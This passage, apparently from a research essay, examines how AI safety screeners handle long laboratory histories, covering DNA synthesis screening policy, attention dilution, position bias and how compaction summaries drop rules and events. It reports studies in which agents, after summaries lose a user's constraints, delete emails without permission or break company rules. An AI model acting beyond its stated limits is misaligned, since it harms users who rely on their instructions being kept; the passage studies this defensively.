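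The US government first issued guidance on nucleic acid screening in 2010 as a voluntary best practice, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), and finalized a revision in 2023. In April 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued stronger rules in its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). The framework required anyone with federal funding for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA from providers that followed it, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* from ASPR, the federal health preparedness agency.

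One of the framework's more demanding steps was due to start on October 13, 2026. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's guide for providers, they were then to use methods that can detect when shorter sequences, bought by the same customer in bulk or "in multiple orders over time", could together make up a sequence of concern. A provider would therefore have to estimate P(harm | proposal, history), not just P(harm | proposal). The guide's wording of this step sets no look-back period, so each provider would apparently have had to choose its own cutoff, in orders or in months.

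The step's legal force was in doubt long before its date arrived. An executive order of May 5, 2025 directed federal agencies to revise or replace the framework. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* describes that order as countermanding the funding requirements and leaving the future of screening uncertain. But no replacement came for well over a year, and some lawyers still treated the October date as real. In *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, Ram (2026) told readers of the legal news service Law360 on October 2 to expect a stricter standard on October 13, and noted that the government still hadn't issued the guidance it had promised.

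The date passed, and 23 days later, on November 5, 2026, the White House replaced the whole framework with the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, describes the new policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026). The October provision may never have taken effect, and it is no longer in force.

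Under the new policy, recipients of federal life sciences funding may buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) with a tool verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They must also check who their customers are, report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes effect in phases over 340 days and will be in full force in October 2027, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a report in China Science Daily. In the same report, Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but warns that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and no certainty of funding.

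NTI does not list a duty to judge one customer's orders together among the requirements. This is weak evidence that the duty was removed, because NTI's short article leaves out much of a long policy and is mostly about which buyers the policy covers.

Eight years of records would make it possible to carry out that duty, whatever became of it. Eight years is also very long compared with a 100-record window. But a retention rule only sets a minimum for how far back someone could look. A supplier could store eight years of orders and still screen each new one by itself. The old orders would then help investigators after an incident but wouldn't help the screener beforehand. Support for such rules is broad. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter signed in June 2026 by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and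 Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American DNA manufacturers.

The history is also limited because the policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers that serve both covered and uncovered customers may decide to screen everyone, as NTI points out, but they aren't required to. NTI wants Congress to extend the rules to all suppliers, and bills with that general aim are before both chambers.

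### Shorter pieces or a longer memory

A provider can also reduce its need for old orders by learning more from each new one. Under the 2024 framework, providers at first compared orders with sequences of concern in stretches of 200 nucleotides. The same October 2026 step that introduced screening over time would have cut this to 50, the length that the health department's guidance already recommended, as ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* notes. People in the field call such a stretch a screening window, but it is a length of DNA, not a rolling window over past records.

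Checking shorter stretches lets a provider recognize a sequence of concern from a smaller part of it. The provider can then find in a single order what it would otherwise have found only by comparing several.

This has practical advantages over keeping a long order history. It works on a customer's first order, and it doesn't depend on anyone having kept the earlier ones or linked them to the right account. It also protects customers' confidentiality better, since a record of everything a laboratory has bought over several years reveals much of its unpublished research. The drawback is more false positives, which somebody has to review. Harmless organisms share many short stretches with their dangerous relatives, so a shorter stretch identifies its source less reliably.

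The 2024 framework called for using both methods at once, which seems right, since they fail for different reasons. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) describe a similar approach at Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity nonprofit, in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. They are working on ways to screen ever shorter fragments, and they write that they are increasingly optimistic about collecting signs of misuse from other parts of the biological supply chain, such as contract research organizations and automated laboratories.

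An ordinary laboratory can get the equivalent of a shorter screening window by making its proposals more informative. If the waste disposal form required the bottle's current contents and cap type, the danger would be visible in the ethanol proposal without any history. Someone would have to look at the bottle, which takes a minute. This is probably the easiest protection against the W7 accident, and it works against any hazard that the form's designer thought of.

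It works less well against the others, where the comparison with DNA no longer holds. DNA screeners know many of the dangerous sequences in advance. NTI reports that under the new policy, NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for determining them. Part of a listed sequence also resembles the whole, so a finer check reveals more. But a cap on a bottle doesn't resemble an explosion at any level of detail, so nobody would find the hazard by reading record 640 more closely.

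### Orders and records held elsewhere

A DNA supplier cannot see what its customers have ordered from other suppliers. *Securing Commercial Nucleic Acid Synthesis*, a set of recommendations for carrying out the 2024 rules, proposes a database to log information about orders. The difficulties include deciding who would run it and how suppliers would protect their customers' trade secrets.

Sharing only the alarming records is easier, and the new policy partly does this. According to NTI, verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. This should help with orders that are worrying in themselves. But like the suspicion-ranked buffer, a central file of flagged orders can miss dangerous combinations, because it includes only records that look suspicious on their own.

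DNA made on a laboratory's own machine doesn't appear in a supplier's order records. The policy requires new machines to block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized, but the screener still checks each job in isolation unless it also has records of the earlier ones.

The problem is easier for laboratories that only want to avoid accidents. The group next door has no reason to hide what it put into a bottle, so a screener, or the person holding the ethanol, can ask. A label can also record what the bottle contains when it moves between groups, but it only helps if someone heeds it, as the nital accident showed.

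## What is missed when the model reads the whole history?

A laboratory can avoid losing anything to truncation by putting the whole history in the context window. The W7 history is about 300,000 tokens long and includes the acid in record 212 and the sealed cap in record 640. Even with all of this text in the window, the model may not use it.

The model may fail to find a record, in which case it would leave out the acid if someone asked what W7 contains. It may find both records but reason worse than it would from a single page, just because the input is long. Or it may answer correctly about both the acid and the cap but never connect the two. Fixing one of these problems may not help with the others. The most popular test of long inputs, in which the model has to retrieve one fact hidden in filler, detects only missed records.

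### How attention thins out

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, networks that move information between tokens by a process called *attention*. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads. For the token it is working on, a head computes a list of numbers called a query. For every token it can draw on, it computes two more lists, a key and a value. It multiplies the query with each key, number by number, and adds up the products. The total is a score, which is high when the query and the key match. The head then converts the scores s into weights w that add up to one:

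$$w_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Finally, it adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight, and passes the sum on.

Because the weights always add up to one, every extra token takes a little weight from the rest. Suppose, as a simplification, that a head treats each record as a single item, and that the relevant record scores 8 points higher than each of the N − 1 others. Its weight is then

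$$\frac{e^8}{e^8 + N - 1}$$

and e⁸ is about 2,981. Among 1,000 records, the relevant one gets a weight of about 0.75. Among 100,000, it gets about 0.03, although neither the record nor its score has changed. To keep a weight of 0.75, its lead would have to grow from 8 points to about 12.6.

Records similar to the relevant one reduce its weight more than unrelated records do. If 12 of the 1,000 records are earlier ethanol rinses that score only one point below the relevant record, its weight drops from 0.75 to 0.17. Laboratory histories contain many near-repeats, so similarity between records may affect a screener more than the length of the history does.

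The arithmetic gives a reason why long inputs could hurt, but not how much they do. A trained model has many heads and can learn larger leads, and a small weight may still carry enough information. Experiments that changed attention weights directly have had mixed results. *Found in the Middle* (2024) corrected a 7-billion-parameter model's attention for position, and the model could then find passages in the middle that it had overlooked. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), Dangal and Shakya raised small models' attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16% to 24% and saw no reliable benefit. Those tokens weren't the facts the models had to find, so this is a weak test of whether more attention would help a screener. But Dangal and Shakya also found that how quickly a model's attention falls off with distance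 didn't predict how well it picked the right fact out of several.

### Where the record stands in the text

The best-known finding about long inputs is that a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave language models a question with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that passage's position. Accuracy was usually highest when the passage came first or last, and lower when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy could drop by more than 20%, and in the worst positions it fell below the 56.1% the model scored with no passages.

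All of those models are now obsolete, and 30 such passages are only about as long as ten W7 records. Even then, the effect depended on the model and the task. Liu and colleagues also replaced the passages with up to 300 pairs of random codes and asked which code was paired with a given one. Claude 1.3 was nearly perfect wherever the pair appeared, while GPT-3.5-Turbo again did worst when the pair was in the middle.

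The curve still appears in recent tests. In *General Decision Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that writes no text and only picks from given options, with a probability for each. Jev therefore resembles a harm screener more closely than a chatbot does. They also tested two general-purpose models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3. The models had to answer a question from a single sentence hidden in 4,000 to 16,000 tokens of unrelated prose. All three did worst when the sentence was near the middle, where Jev's accuracy fell to 80.4%.

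An error rate of nearly 20% on one plainly stated fact is a poor basis for screening, and 16,000 tokens is only about 53 W7 records. Jev was also overconfident in a separate test with known odds, where it gave the most likely option an average probability of 89% when the true figure was 36%. Errors of that size make it unreliable for screening that compares a probability with a threshold.

### Why the middle suffers

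Researchers have proposed several causes, and most of them can be true at once. One is *causal masking*, which lets each token use information only from itself and earlier tokens. The first token can therefore affect the output through every later token, while a late token can do so through only a few. Another is the *residual connection*, which copies a token's current state past each layer, so the last token reaches the output largely intact.

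Three tokens and two layers are enough to produce the curve. If each layer replaces every token with the plain average of itself and the tokens before it, then after two layers the last token consists of 61% of the first token, 28% of the second and 11% of the third. Causal masking alone therefore favors the beginning. If each layer instead keeps half of every token and replaces only the other half with that average, the shares become 32%, 24% and 44%, with the lowest in the middle.

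Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, works out this model for any number of tokens and layers, then compares it with real networks. An untrained 24-layer network with random weights already had the U-shape. Removing its *position encoding*, the part that tells the network how far apart tokens are, made no difference. After training, the network still had the U-shape, but with sharp spikes where one document ended and the next began. Chowdhury used small models with inputs of about 2,000 tokens, and measured how strongly each token influences the output, not how often the model answers correctly.

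Other papers give position encoding a larger role. According to *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), common position encodings favor nearby tokens, which works against causal masking's bias toward the start. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) combines masking, residual connections and position encoding, and its predictions closely match the measured influence of input tokens in 30 combinations of model and dataset. Both papers analyze trained models as well as idealized ones.

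Training data may matter too. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in another paper titled *Lost in the Middle*, trained models from scratch on two simple memory tasks, one requiring recall of the whole input and the other mostly of its latest part. Training on both produced the U-shape. The task about recent items created the advantage at the end of the input. The full-recall task created the advantage at the beginning, helped by models' tendency to attend heavily to the first tokens whatever they are. If that is right, a model's curve depends partly on what its developer trained it for, and may not hold for another model.

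As a history grows, each record's relative position also changes. Record 640 is at the end when it is written, in the middle once there are 1,280 records, and a third of the way through once there are 1,920. A screener with a U-shaped curve might therefore catch the cap this month, miss it next year and catch it again later, with no change to the model. At proposal 1,001, records 212 and 640 are 21% and 64% of the way through, in neither the worst nor the best part of the curve.

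One easy measure is to put the proposal both before and after the history. With causal masking, a model that gets the proposal last processes record 212 before it reaches the proposal's mention of ethanol. When Liu and colleagues put their questions both before and after the material, recall of the paired codes became nearly perfect, but results on the Wikipedia passages, which are more like experiment records, hardly changed.

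### Good recall, worse reasoning

A model may also find all the relevant evidence and still fail. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, padded short problems in mathematics, general knowledge and programming with irrelevant essays. To make recall as easy as they could, they put all the evidence in one block at the start and the question at the end. Separately, they asked the models to recite the evidence and counted even a one-token deviation as a failure.

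Llama-3.1-8B recited the evidence perfectly for 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge questions, both without padding and with the questions padded to 30,000 tokens. But its accuracy on those questions fell by 24.2% with the padding. Overall, Du and colleagues report drops of 13.9% to 85% despite perfect recall.

In one of their examples, a model had to find x3, given that x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 plus 46. Without padding, it answered 146. With 25,000 blank spaces before the question, it restated every condition, wrote that x2 is 100, and then answered that x3 couldn't be worked out because the value of x2 was missing. A screener could fail at W7 in the same way, by listing the acid and the sealed cap and then concluding that the bottle's state is unclear.

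Distance alone can also lower accuracy, so attention dilution can't be the whole explanation. In another experiment, Du and colleagues blocked attention to the padding, so that only the distance between the evidence and the question differed from the short version. With 30,000 blocked tokens in between, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list of 50 still dropped from 97% to 47%. They suspect that the model handles some distances badly because of how it was trained. If so, deleting distracting records wouldn't be enough unless it also shortened the text and closed the large gaps in position.

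Accuracy fell much less in larger models. GPT-4o added the three numbers perfectly at every length when the padding was blank space. On school mathematics, GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 percentage points and Gemini 2.0 improved. Du and colleagues checked exact recall only in two small open models, partly because the larger ones sometimes refused to recite, so it is unclear whether the larger models' errors came from reasoning or from recall.

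Broader tests cover longer inputs, but they can't separate these causes. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open models with 1 billion to 480 billion parameters. Roig, who works for the software vendor Kamiwaza AI, generated business-style documents from a database so that every question had a known answer. For the 26 models tested at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, overall accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points at the longer length. DeepSeek V3.1, the most accurate model at 128,000 tokens, fell from 95.5% to 90.5%, while Llama 3.3 70B fell by 28 points.

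Some models did much worse at 200,000 tokens, although all 11 tested at that length officially supported it. GLM 4.6 scored 93% at 32,000 tokens, 86% at 128,000 and 38% at 200,000. At 200,000 tokens it also invented answers to 72% of the questions about people or things that weren't in the documents, up from 7% at 32,000. A screener that invents records could reject harmless proposals, or approve W7 based on an invented record that somebody emptied the bottle.

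Longer inputs in this study also contained more documents, so the losses reflect both length and a larger number of similar facts that the model could confuse. The study is a reasonable test for judging laboratory histories, because they also accumulate similar facts as they get longer.

It is unclear whether the strongest models of late 2026 have the same problem at 300,000 tokens. Duan and colleagues tested two GPT-6 models, with reasoning switched off, on documents of up to about 20,000 tokens. Two open decision models with 27 billion parameters were more accurate than the GPT-6 models on the long documents, so a model with more general ability doesn't necessarily read more carefully.

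### Models do use the middle

Two studies tested the effect of cutting the middle of a history. Both found that the loss matters, even though the U-shaped curve might suggest that the model makes almost no use of the middle.

In *LooGLE v2*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,934 questions about real legal cases, annual reports, game logs and computer code, with texts of 16,000 to 2 million tokens. They then shortened the texts by removing the middle. Llama-3.1-8B scored 16.0% with 16,000 tokens and 24.2% with 128,000. Both scores are poor, but the improvement indicates that the model used some of the restored text.

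*Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on questions about short statements on people and objects, scattered through passages from old books. When Arjmandi cut the middle three quarters of each text, accuracy fell from 92% to 31%, and fewer than 1% of the texts still contained all the statements. When Arjmandi removed just as much text but kept every statement, accuracy was 95%, about the same as with the full text. Arjmandi notes that a model may still use the middle of a text even if it is hard to use.

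In the same experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 20% to 28% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 33% to 43% when the clutter was removed, but the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, gained almost nothing. Most of these texts were short, with a median of about 7,000 tokens. At that length, a laboratory with a strong model has little reason to remove harmless records, and removing the wrong ones can make the model miss many hazards.

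### Finding both records

To detect the W7 hazard, the model must find two records. If it finds each one 90% of the time, and misses are independent, it finds both 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. That falls to 73% for a hazard that depends on three records and 35% for one that depends on ten. To find both members of a pair 99% of the time, the model must find each one about 99.5% of the time.

Whether the misses are independent hardly matters if the model is good at finding single records. If it finds each record 90% of the time, its chance of finding both is between 80% and 90%, however the misses are related. Independence matters a lot for a weaker model. If it finds each record 60% of the time, its chance of finding both is 36% when misses are independent, but could be anywhere from 20% to 60% when they aren't.

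Roig's results roughly fit this arithmetic. At 32,000 tokens, the largest model in the study, Qwen3 Coder 480B, got 93% right both on questions about one document and on questions that combine several. At 200,000 tokens, it got 82% right on the single-document questions but only 61% on the multi-document ones. If it found each fact independently 82% of the time, it would find both of two facts 67% of the time and all of three 55% of the time. The fit is only rough because the multi-document questions also involved counting, adding and comparing, but missed facts alone could account for most of the gap.

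Independent misses can't account for one of Arjmandi's results. Some of the questions needed one statement and others needed two. A typical two-statement question asks where the football is, given "John picked up the football" and "John went to the garden." With no filler, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 90% of the two-statement questions correctly. With 32,000 tokens of text, it answered 35% to 40% of them correctly, although it still got 95% to 100% of the one-statement questions right. If it had missed each statement independently, it would still have answered about 80% or more of the two-statement questions correctly.

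Each of those figures rests on 20 questions, but the gap is too large to be luck. One likely explanation is that the sentence about the garden doesn't mention the football, so the question gives the model no direct way to look for that sentence. Another is that Opus 4.7 was limited to 256 tokens of output, which leaves little room for working through intermediate steps. GPT-5.5 had up to 2,048 tokens, including hidden reasoning, and scored 92% across all questions and lengths, against 72% for Opus 4.7. The two models differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the room for reasoning made the difference, but a laboratory would be unwise to limit its screener's output so tightly.

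The W7 case is easier than the football example in one respect, because both records and the proposal name the bottle. It would be harder if record 640 read "replaced all caps in cabinet 3 with sealed ones." The model would then also need the record that says W7 is in cabinet 3, and the ethanol proposal doesn't mention a cabinet.

### Why triples are harder than pairs

There is a mathematical reason to expect trouble with combinations. In *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023) studied two idealized tasks on a list of N whole numbers. In the pair task, the network must report for each number whether some number in the list can be added to it to give zero, where counting wraps around at a fixed value M, as hours do on a clock. In the triple task, it must report for each number whether two others can be added to it to give zero.

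A single attention head can solve the pair task for a list of any length because attention compares items two at a time. The head only needs queries and keys that produce a very high score exactly when two numbers add up to zero, which makes all other attention weights negligible.

For triples, no such score exists, because whether a number fits depends on a third number that isn't part of the comparison. Sanford and colleagues prove that a single layer can solve the triple task only if it is very large:

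$$m \cdot p \cdot H > \frac{cN}{\log\log N}$$

Here H is the number of heads, m is the length of their queries and keys, p is the number of bits used for each number, and c is a constant. The layer must therefore grow almost in proportion to the length of the list. The proof resembles the INDEX argument about summaries. If Alice holds one part of the list and Bob holds the rest, a small layer would let them solve a problem by exchanging fewer bits than it is known to require. This result doesn't depend on any unproven assumption about computing.

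In screening, the proposal is one member of the triple, and the model has to find two records that complete it. A history of 1,000 records contains 499,500 pairs to consider for each proposal.

However, the theorem covers only one layer, and real language models have dozens. Sanford and colleagues conjecture, but haven't proved, that deeper networks also need to grow with the list. They also show that some triples are easy to find. If two of the three items are neighbors in the list, two layers are enough, because the first can combine the neighbors and the second can match the result with the third item. If all three are close together, one layer of moderate size is enough.

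Most laboratory hazards probably break down in a similar way. For W7, a model can first connect the acid to the bottle, then the cap to the bottle, and then compare the bottle's state with the ethanol. Each step matches two items through the label "W7." A model that writes out its reasoning can also take these steps one at a time. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a transformer will miss W7. It applies best to hazards with no common label and no partial warning, like the wall switches in the earlier example, and to screeners that answer in a single pass.

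More steps still mean more chances to fail. In a study by He and colleagues, models had to trace chains of function calls in computer code. As the chains grew from two calls to four, Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy fell from 30% to 20% and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 31% to 23%. A third model stayed at about 23%, perhaps because it was mostly guessing.

### Reciting the evidence before judging

If the model can find the records but reasons badly in a long text, it could copy them out and judge from the copy. Du and colleagues tested this method. The model first recites everything in the long input that bears on the question, then answers from a new prompt that contains only the recited text and the question.

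The method helped most on tasks where long inputs had lowered accuracy the most. On school mathematics padded to about 26,000 tokens, it raised the accuracy of Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 35.5% to 66.7%. Some of the benefit came from restating the problem, since Mistral's accuracy also rose from 70.6% to 76.2% without padding. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on questions about collections of documents.

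The gain could be larger with perfect selection. He et al. gave GPT-4.1 questions about company finances, once with the full annual reports and once with only the figures and formulas needed for the answer. It scored 70.75% with the reports and 93.25% with the short version. But whoever picked the material for the short version already knew what the answer required.

Reciting can also make things worse. The second prompt no longer contains the history, so any record the model leaves out of its recitation is lost, as it would be from a summary. Du and colleagues note that small open models did worse with this method on the document questions because they failed to find the right passages.

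Whether to use recitation depends on which failure is more common. Suppose a screener judges W7 correctly 60% of the time from the full history and 95% of the time from a short list containing both records. Reciting then improves accuracy if the model recites both records more than 63% of the time, which means finding each one about 79% of the time if misses are independent.

The instruction for the first step matters a great deal because the evidence in a laboratory history looks like everything else, whereas Du and colleagues' problems came with an obvious block of evidence. A model told to list dangerous records may include the acid and skip the cap, since a cap isn't dangerous. If told to list every record that mentions any container, instrument, material or room in the proposal, it should include both, along with many harmless records. This longer list will lengthen the prompt for the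 second step, but that prompt will still be far shorter than 300,000 tokens. It should also include a warning that the list may be incomplete, so that the model treats a missing fact as unknown rather than absent.

The model can give record numbers instead of copying the records, and ordinary software can then insert the original text. This prevents copying errors and exposes invented records, because a number like 1,412 matches nothing in a 1,000-record history.

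This procedure doesn't help if the model fails to identify a record as evidence. For example, record 880 might note that the building's ventilation will be off until further notice, and the next proposal might be to evaporate a liter of solvent on an open bench. The proposal doesn't mention ventilation, and record 880 doesn't mention solvents or that bench. The model will recite record 880 only if it has already identified that airflow might be relevant to the proposal, and by then it has done most of the safety judgment.

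## Which steps do summaries drop, and why?

Whoever summarizes a history usually has to do it before the next proposal exists, and so has to guess which records will matter. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026), of the UK funding agency Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describe Albert, a research system that makes this guess. They tested it in five simulated worlds, where it had to discover invented laws of nature by experiment. A language model plays several roles in turn. The Theorist proposes hypotheses and experiments, the Director chooses an experiment, and the Technician carries it out. When the log approaches the context limit, the Chronicler compresses its older entries into a knowledge base. The Theorist then works from the knowledge base and the recent part of the log.

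Rowstron and Chadha list "loss of information during summarisation" as one possible cause of failed runs, but give no figure for how often it happens. In a simulated world, the worst result of such a loss is that a law goes undiscovered. If the same design ran a real laboratory, the Chronicler's summaries would also determine which facts about bottles, caps and ovens reach a screener that reads only the knowledge base and the recent log.

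*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent for designing neural networks that ran into the same limit. It had to read its whole research log at the start of every session, but the log eventually grew too long for it to attend to effectively. The agent then wrote a short document of "empirical laws" and read that in addition to the log. This is safer than Albert's method because the summary doesn't replace anything, although the agent may still overlook records in such a long log. In both systems, the summary mainly records general findings, so there is little reason to include a detail like a new cap on a waste bottle, which isn't evidence for or against any of them.

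### Summaries for continuing the work

*Compaction* means replacing the older text in a model's context with a summary so that work can continue. Most coding agents do it automatically. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. When the token count reaches a limit, typically 90% to 95% of the context window, the software asks the model to summarize its work so far. It then discards the old context and starts a new one with the standing instructions, the summary and a request to carry on.

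The summary prompt in their experiments calls for information "helpful for continuing the conversation". This includes what the agent has done, what it is working on, which files it is changing, what comes next, the user's lasting requests and constraints, and important technical decisions with the reasons for them.

That list is sensible for a programmer, but the new cap in record 640 fits it badly. The job is finished, requires no next step, and has no stated reason, so it could only go under what the agent has done, along with hundreds of other finished jobs. A summary that says "routine waste handling" is good by the standards of this request.

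Models also tend to keep some kinds of information over others. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) tested 13 models by having them summarize technical texts in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, then checking which questions could still be answered from each summary. Summaries of clinical trials usually gave the topic and the medical condition even at 10 words, but the study design and the statistical significance of the results appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more.

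On a scale from 1 to 5, summaries of discussion sections from astrophysics papers scored 4.6 for preserving the study's place in its wider field and 1.1 for preserving its limitations. Limitations are perhaps the part of a scientific paper most like the facts a safety screener needs, since they describe what might be wrong with the work.

When the researchers asked models directly how important limitations were for a summary, the models rated them 3.6 on average. A model may therefore rate a kind of information as fairly important and still leave it out, so telling it to keep whatever matters for safety may not be enough. The astrophysicists who served as the study's human experts gave limitations only 2.3, so a person might well have dropped them too. Overall, the models' choices matched the experts' ratings only weakly, but the experts also disagreed widely among themselves.

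These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may select facts better. But the overlap between summaries is likely to matter whatever the model. When a model summarized the same text five times, it mostly kept the same facts, and models from different companies kept broadly similar ones. A second summary, even from another company's model, will therefore probably omit much of what the first omitted.

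### Rules that disappear

Most research on what compaction loses has looked at instructions. Salle and colleagues asked AI agents to rebuild existing programs from scratch, with three rules against cheating. The rules, which appeared only once, at the start, prohibited copying the original program, using the internet and submitting anything derived from the original. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, although the instructions for writing it explicitly called for lasting constraints.

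The models differed in how many of the three rules they left out. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary and never omitted all three. GPT-5.4 omitted an average of 1.76, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73, with 80% of its summaries containing none of the rules.

Salle and colleagues extracted 269 constraints that users had stated in 44 real recorded sessions between programmers and coding agents. The next summary preserved 81% of them. It lost 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, compared with 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of the limits on what the agent could change or do. When a second AI model judged the same summaries, the measured overall loss was 24.5% instead of 19%, but requirements about what to build were still lost least often.

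Their explanation is that a model writing a summary keeps the information needed to continue the task, and rules are needed only to continue it *correctly*. Requirements are also easier to recover than rules, because the agent can often infer them from the code it has already written, whereas a rule like "don't touch the login page" leaves no trace in any file. The same reasoning applies to W7, since nobody needs to know what is in the bottle to finish the day's work, and nobody can tell by looking at the sealed bottle whether it contains acid.

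The loss is also hard to notice because the work carries on as before. In an example from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a user asks an agent to suggest emails to delete and adds, "don't act until I tell you to." The agent complies at first. After compaction, the summary describes the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent deletes emails without asking.

Task scores are a poor way to detect that summaries have dropped safety information. Salle and colleagues varied the compaction limit from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lower limit, GPT-5.4 summarized its work about 15 times per run on average, instead of twice, yet its scores hardly changed. Scores also hardly changed for Claude Opus 4.6, which summarized less often. Only GPT-5.3-Codex clearly did worse, scoring 0.38 instead of about 0.60 at reproducing the results of research papers. A laboratory that judges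 its summaries by whether experiments still succeed could therefore lose a lot of safety information without noticing.

Saving the full log to disk before each compaction didn't raise the scores either, although the summary included the file's location. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 0.38 to about 0.24 on the research papers. This comparison measured task performance, so it doesn't show whether the agents used the file to recover lost rules. But a saved log only helps if the agent has a reason to open it. In early runs of Albert, some agents searched old logs they could access, presumably because they expected to find answers there. A screener that reads "routine waste handling" in a summary has no such reason to open the log.

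### When a lost rule matters

Agents don't always break a rule that a summary has left out. In the cheating tests, Salle and colleagues found that agents broke 0.6% of the rules missing from the summary before the next compaction, compared with 0.3% of the rules still in it. That difference could easily be due to chance. In the recorded sessions, half of the missing constraints never became relevant again.

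Each test in *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) gives an agent a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company, then a series of ordinary tasks, and then a request that would break the rule. With the full history in view, none of the seven models broke a rule. After one compaction, they did so in 30% of cases, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. When given no rule, they took the same kinds of action in 47% of cases.

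These results are compatible with Salle and colleagues' because they measure different things. Chen's 30% is the chance of a violation when someone makes the forbidden request. Such requests are rare in ordinary work, so few violations occur even if most summaries omit the rule. Dangerous combinations are also rare, so a laboratory could work from defective summaries for years before someone adds an ethanol rinse to the wrong bottle.

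Chen also tested whether the missing rule caused the violations. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule when it had the full 5,900-token history, so length alone wasn't the problem. It broke the rule in 60% of cases when given a summary without it, and putting the rule back into the same summary returned the rate to zero.

In another test, one model wrote the summary and another acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of cases when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. The choice of summarizer mattered more than the choice of agent. No screener can tell two histories apart if their summaries are the same, so a laboratory that pays for an excellent screener could still miss hazards if a cheap model writes the summaries.

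Shorter summaries lost the rule more often. When Chen cut the length limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that preserved the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Fifteen words is an extreme limit, but even at 300 words about one in eight summaries lost the rule, though it was the only one they had to preserve.

Violations rose mostly for rules that a model couldn't have known from its training. They rose by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not deleting a production database. Likewise, a model already knows from training that nitric acid and ethanol react, but it can't know from training what someone poured into bottle W7.

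Chen's remedy is *pinning*, in which the software keeps the rules outside the text to be summarized and inserts them word for word after every compaction. This took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero in all seven models. The agents still completed 99% of the permitted requests, so pinning didn't make them overcautious. It only works for rules that someone can write in advance, however. A laboratory could pin "never add ethanol to nitric acid waste," but the screener would still need record 212 to know that the rule applies to W7.

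### From rules to past events

The studies by Salle and colleagues and by Chen track rules, but a harm screener mainly needs past events. A rule is phrased as an instruction, so it looks important, and the request for a summary may explicitly mention rules. The record of a cap has neither advantage, which suggests that summaries may drop events more often than rules. However, the request also covers what the agent has done, and many events leave traces elsewhere, such as in files, labels or stock lists.

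The most direct comparison suggests that summaries lose facts about particular events more often than other information. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) compares how well three types of information survived when a model summarized conversations three times while new material kept arriving. General knowledge survived at 62.0%, corrections about how to do something at 36.3%, and facts about particular events at 31.5%. If the losses are independent, both events in a pair would survive about one time in ten.

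Heavy compression is less worrying when the model can tell that information is missing. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) compressed 2,000 facts about drugs into a summary of about 3,000 characters and asked Claude about 20 of them. The summary had lost 60%. Large losses were inevitable with 1.5 characters per fact, but Claude gave no wrong answers and said each time that the information was gone. A screener that did the same would treat the contents of W7 as unknown rather than harmless. But Claude was asked about each fact directly, whereas the screener receives an ethanol proposal and has to think of asking what is in W7.

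Medical notes are closer to laboratory histories because they describe what happened to one patient over time, and later decisions depend on them. They also contain dangerous combinations, such as an allergy recorded in an old note and a prescription written today.

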